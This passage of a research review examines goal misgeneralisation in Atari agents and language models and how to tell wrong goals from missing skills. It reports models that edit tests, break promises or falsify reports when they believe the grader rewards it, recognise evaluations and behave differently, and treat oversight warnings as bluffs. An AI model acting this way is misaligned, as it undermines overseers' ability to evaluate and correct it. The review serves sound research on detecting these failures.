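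They found this shortcut by reading an agent's policy. Their agents turn the picture into a list of objects and the distances between them, then choose each action with a decision tree. In the Pong position they examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They suggest that the paddle is a more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

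To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. The deep networks' drop was surprising because importance maps, which are similar to the attribution maps used on CoinRun, had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. The maps showed only that an object mattered, not how the network used it, but an observer would have concluded from them that the agents were watching the ball.

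A missing opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might disrupt a network by itself. The *Lazy Enemy* variant avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the vertical position of the opponent's paddle with its previous value, so the paddle stays where it was when it returned the ball. Once the agent hits the ball back, the opponent moves normally again.

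Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had trained only on ordinary Pong. To compare them, they measured how far each score rose or fell relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{variant}} - R_{\text{variant}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, which is about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. A change of −100% means the player does no better than random. The last column of the table shows the change for the Pong scores, calculated with this formula.

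| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy Enemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO, shown only the objects | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| Human novices | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The first four agents learn to estimate the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust a policy directly. When the agents saw the full picture, the scores of five of the six collapsed. IMPALA lost only 3 points, although it was a weaker player to begin with. PPO also kept most of its score when the background was removed from the picture. So agents often learn to depend on the opponent's paddle, but not always.

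The Lazy Enemy variant is not harder to learn than ordinary Pong. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 on the variant, but agents trained on the variant itself scored 18.1. An agent also doesn't need to see the opponent. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects before training, their decision-tree agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see it. The agents trained without that information could also play when the opponent was invisible.

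### Is it a wrong goal or a missing skill?

The HackAtari paper calls the Pong result goal misgeneralisation. On this account, the agent learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which worked as well as following the ball throughout training. The decision tree supports this explanation because it compares the heights of the two paddles. Against a lazy opponent, such an agent would keep its paddle level with the stationary one and return only the balls that arrived at that height.

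But a score of −15 doesn't show that the agents did this. In CoinRun, the character visibly runs with skill to the far wall. An agent that keeps missing the ball in Pong seems to play badly and isn't obviously achieving anything else.

The same result could therefore be a capability failure, since the agent may still have been trying to return the ball but no longer been able to locate it. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition doesn't settle the question either, because these studies did not test whether a little more tuning would bring out the ability to return the ball.

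The way agents win points also counts somewhat against the idea that their only goal is to match the other paddle's position. According to the study that discovered the shortcut, a winning shot usually has to come off the outer 3 pixels at either end of a 16-pixel paddle, which sends the ball away at a steep angle. An agent whose only goal was to stay level with its opponent would have no reason to aim for the edge. But training could have produced a rule such as "stay a few pixels above the other paddle", which would win points while ignoring the ball. A rule that simple might not pass the formal test for competent pursuit.

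A useful next variant would move the opponent's paddle along a path unrelated to the ball and record where the agent's paddle goes. If the agent's paddle moved erratically, its play would have broken down, and there would be no evidence of another goal. If it followed the opponent's paddle accurately, the agent would be doing something competently, but it might still be trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball would go.

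An experimenter can separate these explanations only if the agent is able to find the ball without help from the opponent. The experimenter could briefly train the agent with the opponent hidden until it reliably returned the ball, then bring back the visible opponent with its misleading movements. If the agent followed the opponent's paddle and let the ball go past, a lack of skill would be a poor explanation. If it returned the ball, the paddle had probably been only a cue. How quickly the agent learned during the extra training would also show whether it met Shah and colleagues' condition. The extra training might change the agent's goal, so it should be as short as possible.

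For now, Pong is strong evidence that many agents depend on the opponent's paddle but only weak evidence that they have the wrong goal.

### Easier games and lower scores

Delfosse and colleagues (2025) focus on variants that should be at least as easy as the original, because a lower score on a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty. They tested the six kinds of agent on 17 games, with one to four variants of each. Every kind had a lower average score on the variants than on the originals. In a set of 15 games with one variant each, IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 games, and the other agents did worse.

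People recruited online also played the games, to check that the 15 variants were easy. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played the variant for another 15. The final data cover 128 people. From original to variant, average scores rose clearly in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant had a different maze. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0.

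The comparison favours people in some ways. They always played the variant last, so practice may explain part of their improvement, and they could keep learning while they played. The sample instructions for Freeway included a warning that the cars would be stopped. The agents had no warning and could not learn during the test. The human results are still good evidence that most of these variants are easy for people, but they don't show why the agents fail.

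Several of the largest drops have little to do with a wrong goal. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay and fight. When a variant removes the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0. This drop is mainly a problem with the reward. In the 2024 experiments, even PPO agents trained on this variant scored 0, so PPO did not find it easy to learn, although people found it easy to play.

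In Boxing, by contrast, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the researchers coloured the agent's boxer red. The rules and the reward were unchanged, so the agent had probably failed to recognise its own boxer. An average over all the variants mixes failures like this with cases like Pong, so it can't show how often agents have the wrong goal.

### Fixed edits or generated levels

Finished games have some advantages over environments built for research. Professional designers made them for human players, so the researcher has less opportunity to build in the failure that the test is meant to find. Koch and colleagues deliberately kept the cheese in one corner, but nobody designed Pong's opponent to reveal the ball's position to a learning agent. Many researchers also use these games, so Delfosse and colleagues (2025) could download most of their agents instead of training them. Their results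 therefore show that the weakness exists in agents that other people built for ordinary purposes.

The main weakness of editing existing games is that it produces few variants. HackAtari lists six variants of Pong, four of which only make the ball drift in some direction. For Breakout, it offers five colours for the player and five for the blocks, and *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests all 25 combinations. A maze generator, by contrast, can produce thousands of new layouts with the cheese in different places, so a tester can estimate how often an agent fails across a distribution of levels.

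Playing a fixed variant more often doesn't solve this problem. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) give a 95% confidence interval of −17 to −13 for PPO in Lazy Enemy Pong. The interval reflects differences between training runs and small random disturbances during play. It shows how consistently PPO fails against this opponent, but not how PPO would do against opponents that move differently.

An agent trained on one unchanging game may also have memorised parts of it, which is much less likely after training on 100,000 CoinRun levels. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) argue that simplified games avoid this problem because a competent player should find them easy. However, a scene that looks simpler to a person can still be unlike anything in the network's training.

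Developers can also tune their agents to a small, public set of variants. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's changes as it becomes more popular. Researchers still use it to compare new methods. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains agents on 13 original games and then tests them on modified versions.

Rewriting the games in open code can combine some advantages of both approaches. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games this way. Experimenters can edit the rules directly, including the ladders in Kangaroo that HackAtari couldn't move, and randomise parts of a game during training. A PPO agent can finish 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to train many agents on different mixes of levels.

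The rebuilt games are not exact copies, and the researchers don't expect an agent trained on an original game to transfer directly to the new version. But agents trained on the two versions learn at similar rates and find some of the same shortcuts. The researchers warn that some edits may change the objective or the best strategy, which would make a drop in score ambiguous. Still, a tester could generate a new path for the opponent's paddle in every rally of Pong and measure how closely the agent follows it. This would keep a game designed for people but test the agent against far more than one lazy opponent.

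## Tests on language models

A language model can play the same kinds of games as the agents described so far if an experimenter writes out each level as text. But part of its goal comes from the prompt, the text that tells it what to do, so a poor result may come from unclear instructions. Outsiders usually don't know what a developer trained a large model on, so they can't list which elements coincided with reward in training, as they can for CoinRun. The model may also notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

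In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) show how much the prompt can matter. They converted nine small grid games into text. In some, the visible score omits something the designers care about, which a hidden score includes. Their prompts gave the grid and the available moves but not the objective. In Boat Race, where the aim is to complete laps of a track, one version of the model Qwen3-235B had an average hidden score of −9. Telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22. Another version, which reasons at length before each move, scored 48 with no stated aim. Stating the goal closed about half of the gap between the two versions.

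A good score can be just as misleading. In another game, the reasoning version earned a high hidden score because it didn't avoid a tile that can shut the agent down. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, edited the environment, much as researchers did in the maze experiments. They showed GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, a whole grid as text and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The model made more mistakes as the grids became larger and had more walls.

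The first test changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of performance. This is some evidence against a simple habit such as heading for the top right. But if the original grids had random starts and goals, such a habit would help about as often in the original grids as in the transformed ones, so this comparison could miss it.

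Next, they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Only about 3% of its moves were not optimal, and 75% of those took it towards the key. Aimless moves would do so about half the time, because almost every step brings the model either closer to the key or further away. The 75% is therefore evidence of a moderate attraction to the key.

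Another set of grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. Each grid had a matched control with the same layout but no key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, the difference is about four runs and could easily be due to chance. The pickup rate is better evidence of a preference for the key, if the model would otherwise take each route about half the time. The control grids could have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include how often the model took that route without the key. Picking up the key also adds no steps, so it reveals a preference without harming the intended goal.

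Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. In Keys and Chests, researchers could trace a similar habit to levels they had built. Arghal and colleagues did not control the model's training, so their explanation remains a guess.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong internal picture of the grid. They trained *probes*, small networks that read the model's internal activity, to predict what was on each square. The best probes were right about 70% to 76% of the time. On average they placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, but they were poor at locating walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map a probe had reconstructed. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves in the real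 grid were right on this map.

Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid, which would make them failures of skill. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed map did. Altering the activity of a single layer also did not change the model's choices, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. The probes had no category for keys, so they can't explain the model's interest in keys.

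### When the right answer is always A

Experimenters can know what was correlated with reward in training if they train the language model themselves. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, using a setup closely analogous to CoinRun. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. Control models were trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. All the models were then tested on 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

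| Model | Position of correct answer in training | Test accuracy | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

A model that always chooses A gets about a quarter of the shuffled questions right, and the two biased models did little better than that. Some larger Qwen models received the same training and stayed accurate.

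The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Mishra and colleagues could check the models' skill separately from their choice of answer. In one problem, a biased model correctly worked out a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An automated judge flagged correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of answers from the biased Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6% for its control. The rates were 19% and 0% under a stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the right answer. The judge may overcount, because it flagged 31% of answers from a small Gemma model trained on shuffled answers, while the stricter check flagged 6%. But both measures were much higher for the biased Qwen2.5-3B than for its control, so a loss of mathematical skill is a poor explanation for many of its wrong answers.

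The bias towards option A also appeared outside maths. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but never when it was option B. Without swapping the options, a tester might have concluded that the maths training had changed the model's values.

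To see whether the habit was reversible, they trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. According to the judge, the rate of correct reasoning with a wrong choice fell from 66% to under 1% in Qwen2.5-3B. This model seems to meet the further-tuning condition in Shah and colleagues' definition. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered less well. In two of its training runs, it still chose A for about 84% of the questions in a short test of other school and college subjects, so a tester who checked only maths could have missed much of the remaining habit.

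Mishra and colleagues tested only a perfect correlation between position and reward, and a weaker one might have had less effect. Their first stage of training also rewarded answers that gave only a letter, so the models may have learned to choose A before reasoning played any part in their answers.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

A model might learn to do whatever it expects its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a model that wants the same things as the developers. Moving objects around can't separate the two, because what correlates with reward is now the grader's preference. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI,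 therefore changed what models believed about that preference.

Their method, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader and another party want opposite things. For example, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer loops. A second world reverses these preferences.
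2. A language model turns each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so a model can't simply copy behaviour from them.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on the documents from the first world and another copy on those from the second.
4. Both copies do the same tasks. The prompts don't mention anyone's preferences, so the copies have to rely on what they learned from the documents.
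5. The researchers measure how often each copy shows the behaviour in question and subtract one rate from the other.

If R is the rate of behaviour f, G the grader and D the other party, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is the rate when the grader wants f and the other party wants the opposite, and the second is the rate when their preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

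Højmark and colleagues put both parties in the documents because changing beliefs about only one had failed. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would agree and started using them. A model with the goal of pleasing users might also adopt the grader's style, assuming that users liked it too. Stating in the documents that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

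To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model with published weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version preferred. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

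### A promise that depended on the grader

The main experiment used checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (copies saved at different points in training). They came from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and none had received safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding work only by breaking that promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

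| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's by about 2. Both copies of the late checkpoint began with the same skills, but one usually broke the promise while the other usually kept it, so a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

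The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, while reading that it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise. We would expect this if the model already assumed that finishing the task earned reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate to well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model think more about honesty in general.

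The same trend appeared in coding style, where neither choice is more honest. Over four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The models may not have been knowingly defying the developers in most of these cases. On the four sets of coding tasks where the researchers checked, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the grader's preference but almost never anyone else's. A model that recalls only the grader's preference is still reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, but it is less worrying than one that recalls the developers' preference and overrides it. Some published transcripts show the late checkpoint recalling both preferences and following the grader's. Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more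 often, so better recall might explain part of the trend. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the trend and concluded that none adequately accounted for it.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests that checked its work. On short Python tasks, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

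Teaching a model good rules beforehand may not prevent it from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on coding tasks with exploitable rewards and then tested them on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests contradict the written task, so a model can pass only by cheating. Training raised gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3% to 38%. Copies that had first learned a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, still learned to cheat, even when the training continued to reward following the rules. The reward was faulty in both these experiments and Redwood's, so they are not examples of goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense.

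### Why more varied training may not help

Adding a small share of levels with moved coins to training greatly improved the CoinRun agents, but Højmark and colleagues argue that varying the training tasks may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on every training task, however varied the tasks are, so training does not push it toward a different goal.

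Adding tasks where the grader and the developers disagree would make the problem worse, because a model that followed the developers' wishes would earn less reward on those tasks than a reward-seeking model. Scoring a finished model with the training reward would not reveal the problem, because a reward-seeking model aims for a high score.

The argument assumes that the model can predict its grader well. A commenter on the LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* guessed that realistic tasks and complex grading criteria make such prediction harder. The easiest way to score well may then be to do what the user wants. If so, varied training could help by making the grader harder to predict, though the commenter offered no experimental evidence.

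### Tests that a model recognises

A simpler way to test for reward-seeking is to state the conflict in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this and found that both the early and the late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the late one. The results for a newer model, gpt-5.5, depended on small changes in wording. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding a line that labelled the task "subtle_bug" changed these gaps to −9 and −5.

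The researchers' main explanation is that models recognise the stated conflict as a test. In one response, gpt-5.5 wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" But responses this clear were rare, and in most, the researchers couldn't tell which thought had led to the final choice. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which could have reduced its gap.

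Højmark and colleagues trust the document method more, partly because it produced the trend they expected. That reason is somewhat circular, since both methods had correctly identified the preferences the researchers had given other models. The changes in gpt-5.5's results are a better reason to distrust tests that state the conflict in the prompt.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) provides separate evidence that o3 became more likely to recognise tests over the same capabilities training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model expressed awareness of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while on capability tests it stayed at zero. *Metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't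 explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a task about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a task where the model learned that answering too well would block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether metagaming fell so much on the log task because the model acts well for better reasons or because it has stopped writing these thoughts down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in its environments, and that this gives only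 a lower bound on how often they recognise a test.

A model may also disbelieve the prompt. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, another LessWrong post, describes a small test in which a hint that odd numbers earn reward conflicts with a direct instruction. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning in such cases, and it often seemed to reason that the warning was a bluff. The test therefore can't show how the model would act if it believed the warning.

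### How far to trust the belief test

Training on documents avoids putting an obvious clue in the prompt, but it also changes the model. Højmark and colleagues assume that the training changes only the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after training. They searched about 80,000 responses for signs that models doubted the documents and found only one. A model could still have doubts that it doesn't write down, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models that might notice the implanted beliefs.

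A small gap is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the results were reliable, and models sometimes failed to use the new information even when they could repeat it on request. So if a new model shows no gap, it might not seek reward, or the documents might not have worked. Differences in how convincing the documents are could also favour one party. The researchers argue that this can't explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint trained on the same documents.

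The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Højmark and colleagues also compared only a few parties, so they can't rule out that something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, has more influence than the grader.

There is also disagreement about how much of models' everyday misbehaviour comes from reward-seeking. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes the flexible pursuit of reward from habits that earned reward in training and now persist where they serve no purpose. It argues that many common problems look like habits, because they continue even when the user makes clear that they are unwelcome. In the discussion, one of Højmark's co-authors cited the belief experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The post's writer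 agreed, but maintained that this depends on the situation.

The belief experiments are good evidence that habit is not the whole explanation, at least for the late o3 checkpoint. A fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means would not have disappeared when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Researchers could find out how often this holds in everyday use by running the belief test on ordinary requests and checking whether the unwelcome behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about its grader.

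## Controls, and errors that blur the two failures

A tester can vary the right element and still confuse a failure of skill with a failure of goal. The tester may measure skill on one set of levels and goals on another, change more than intended, or train too few agents to see how much agents differ. Most of these errors are fairly easy to fix.

### Measuring skill and goal on the same levels

Langosco and colleagues graphed the failures of CoinRun agents trained with different shares of moved coins. They counted deaths and stuck runs on training levels, and runs that went past the coin on test levels. They had a good reason for using different measures, as discussed earlier, but the graph doesn't show how many runs on the test levels ended in death or got stuck.

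The graph would show the same values for two agents that both fail on 3% of training levels and run past the coin on 40% of test levels, even if their other test results differed. One might take the coin in 57% of test levels and die in 3%, while the other takes it in only 25% and dies in 35%.

The 40% is still good evidence of a wrong goal, since an agent can't reach the end of a level without skill. Comparing agents by their goal failures is riskier, because these also fall when an agent dies more often before reaching the end. In the 2021 version of the experiment, which counted both outcomes on test levels, capability failures rose as coins moved more often in training, so some of the fall in goal failures may have come from runs that ended early.

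*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* avoids this problem by scoring each agent on the intended goal and the proxy goal in the same test levels, and also on the intended goal in ordinary levels. The three scores can be read together as follows.

| Intended goal, ordinary levels | Intended goal, test levels | Proxy goal, test levels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The agent is skilled but has the wrong goal |
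| High | Low | Low | Its skill broke down, or it has a goal that nobody scored |
| High | High | Low | It pursues the intended goal |
| High | High | High | The levels don't separate the two goals |
| Low | Low | Low | It never learned the task |

The scores are easiest to interpret in the maze with cheese and a dish, where touching either object ends the episode, so no episode can earn both scores unless the objects share a square. If the mouse could have reached at least one object but earned neither score, it failed to navigate to either.

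A tester can also make the two failures easier to tell apart by choosing a task that is easy for the agent. Arghal and colleagues showed their language model the whole grid partly for this reason. They had found that language models, including frontier models, did poorly and often retraced their steps when shown only part of a grid, which made it hard to tell a weak goal from weak navigation.

### When the edit changes more than one thing

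Moving an object can make a level unsolvable, as when random walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. It can also create an obstacle: once the dish is away from the cheese, a mouse that wants the cheese has to walk around the dish, because touching it ends the episode. The two were always together in training, so the mouse never had a reason to avoid the dish. If it accidentally touches the dish on the way to the cheese, it will look as if it wanted the dish.

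A similar problem may have affected the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Langosco and colleagues left out runs in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, but they don't mention doing the same for runs in which the gem was on the way to the line. Their mazes have only one route between any two squares, so in those runs even an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first. This could have inflated the 89% preference for the gem.

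Distance also affects how often an agent succeeds. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested chose a best move 97% of the time in grids of 7 by 7 squares and 79% of the time in grids of 15 by 15. It was always right in fully open grids, but right 67% of the time in the most maze-like ones. Even occasional errors add up over a long route. An agent that gets each move right 95% of the time completes a 10-step route without a mistake in 60% of runs, and a 20-step route in 36%. If a tester moves the cheese twice as far away, the agent may reach it less often within the time limit even though its goal hasn't changed.

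One control is to train a reference agent on levels like those in the test, but its success doesn't prove that the original agent had the necessary skills.

Another control is to edit the environment without changing its difficulty. Arghal and colleagues, for example, reflected and rotated their grids, which doesn't change the length of the shortest route. They also compared each grid with its own transformed copy, which is more sensitive than comparing the averages of two unrelated sets.

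This would work well in the maze where the cheese is always in the top left corner during training. Mirroring a training maze from left to right moves the cheese to the top right without changing the length of the route. If the mouse still goes to the top left corner, it has passed up cheese that was no further away than in training.

Even a mirrored maze may be somewhat harder for the mouse, which has mostly practised moving up and to the left. A mirrored CoinRun level would be much harder for its agent, which has had little reason to run left. Levels that are equally hard for a shortest-path program may not be equally hard for a trained network.

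To catch accidental changes, like the mismatch between the two versions of CoinRun, experimenters can run the editing program but have it put the object back in its usual place. If the agent does worse than in training, something else has changed.

### Does the agent recognise the object?

Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere, and might instead go competently to the wrong position. They count this as goal misgeneralisation, but failing to recognise the coin sounds more like a lack of skill.

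An agent might want coins but be able to detect them only beside a wall. When the coin is in the middle of the level, the agent doesn't see it and sensibly heads for the place where coins have always been. Better vision would fix its behaviour without any change to its goal. A little evidence suggests that this happens in CoinRun. jbkjr and Langosco thought their network's coin detection depended on context, although the mismatch between versions makes this less certain.

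On the other hand, training never required the network to distinguish a coin from a coin beside a wall. If it responds only to coins beside walls, it seems odd to say that it wants coins in general but overlooks most of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. The 10 points for a coin in the middle of a level are part of the reward function, so an agent that hasn't learned about them would have a failure of goal. But touching the coin also ends the level, which is a fact about how the environment works, so this distinction doesn't settle which failure it is.

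Zhao argues in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the two failures overlap, because judging a target is itself a skill. Zhao studied agents that plan by imagining situations and choosing one to aim for. In one game, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't put either down. About 3% of the targets it imagined were impossible in the game. Another 5% or so were possible but unreachable from the agent's current situation, such as being without the sword after picking it up.

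An agent that sets off towards such a target has both chosen a bad goal and misjudged what it can do. Zhao added a component that estimates how many steps each target would take to reach, so that the agent could reject hopeless ones. The agent then chose hopeless targets less often and did better in unfamiliar levels. In Zhao's view, this reduces both kinds of failure. The argument applies most clearly to agents that choose explicit targets, which the CoinRun agent isn't known to do. But the agent in Keys and Chests that tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory made a similar mistake.

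Some cases are easier to classify. When the line disappeared from the shrunken picture, an agent couldn't have recognised it, whereas the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied still encoded the cheese's position when the mouse ignored the cheese.

The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from their language model fall between these cases. In grids with few walls, 88% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map, compared with 37% in the most maze-like grids. This suggests a faulty picture of the grid explains more of the mistakes when there are few walls. But more moves are correct in an open grid, so a random mistake is also more likely to be correct on a slightly wrong map.

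For CoinRun, a tester could train only the network's lower layers to locate coins, without rewarding the agent for reaching them. If the agent then went to coins that had been moved, it had probably been failing to recognize them. If the layers located the coins accurately but the agent still ran past them, the wrong goal would be a better explanation. Until someone runs this test, it seems reasonable to say that the agent behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and to leave the cause open.

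### Goals that nobody thought to test

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goals other than the ones they suggest, such as going towards a tall wall that faces left, might explain their agents' behaviour. They consider it enough to show that one plausible proxy exists. That is reasonable for demonstrating the failure, but not for predicting what the agent will do next.

An untested proxy can mislead in either direction. An agent may pass every test while relying on a cue that the tester never varied. It may also skilfully pursue a goal the tester didn't list, and look incompetent because it scores poorly on everything that was measured.

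The original colour and shape test allowed for two explanations, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that much of the agents' behaviour depended on which colour channel they used to detect the target. In Pong, researchers discovered the role of the opponent's paddle only after reading an agent's decision tree.

The level generator is a good place to look for other proxies, because anything it always does the same way could be one. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, beside a wall and far from the start. Varying these three features independently gives eight kinds of level. Ten such features would give 1,024 kinds, which a generator can still manage.

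A tester can also search for failures without naming a proxy in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses an adversary that looks for any level where the agent earns much less than it could, so designers don't need to know the proxy. A tester could run the same search on a finished agent and then look for what the worst levels have in common. The search would also turn up levels that are simply too hard, so the tester would still have to check whether the agent was competently doing something else.

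### How much searching an example took

A reader of the forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, which accompanied the paper by Shah and colleagues, asked how much "coaxing" the examples had needed. Rohin Shah replied from memory that the amount varied a lot.

The group knew from the start which failure they wanted to show in Monster Gridworld, but they had to adjust the game a lot to get clean results. At first, the agents ran from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the group made the monsters faster. The agents also moved almost at random, perhaps because the board had so many apples and shields that planning a route helped little.

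Tree Gridworld was originally meant to be a never-ending version of the same game. The group couldn't find a learning algorithm that worked, and the agents often didn't even learn to collect shields. They eventually removed the shields and built the example around chopping trees. In contrast, an example in which the language model Gopher asks redundant questions worked immediately.

Some of these changes made the agents competent enough to test their goals. But speeding up the monsters also stopped agents from outrunning them, a strategy that had made shields less necessary. The published result is therefore good evidence that agents can come to overvalue shields when they can't outrun the monsters, but weak evidence about games where they can.

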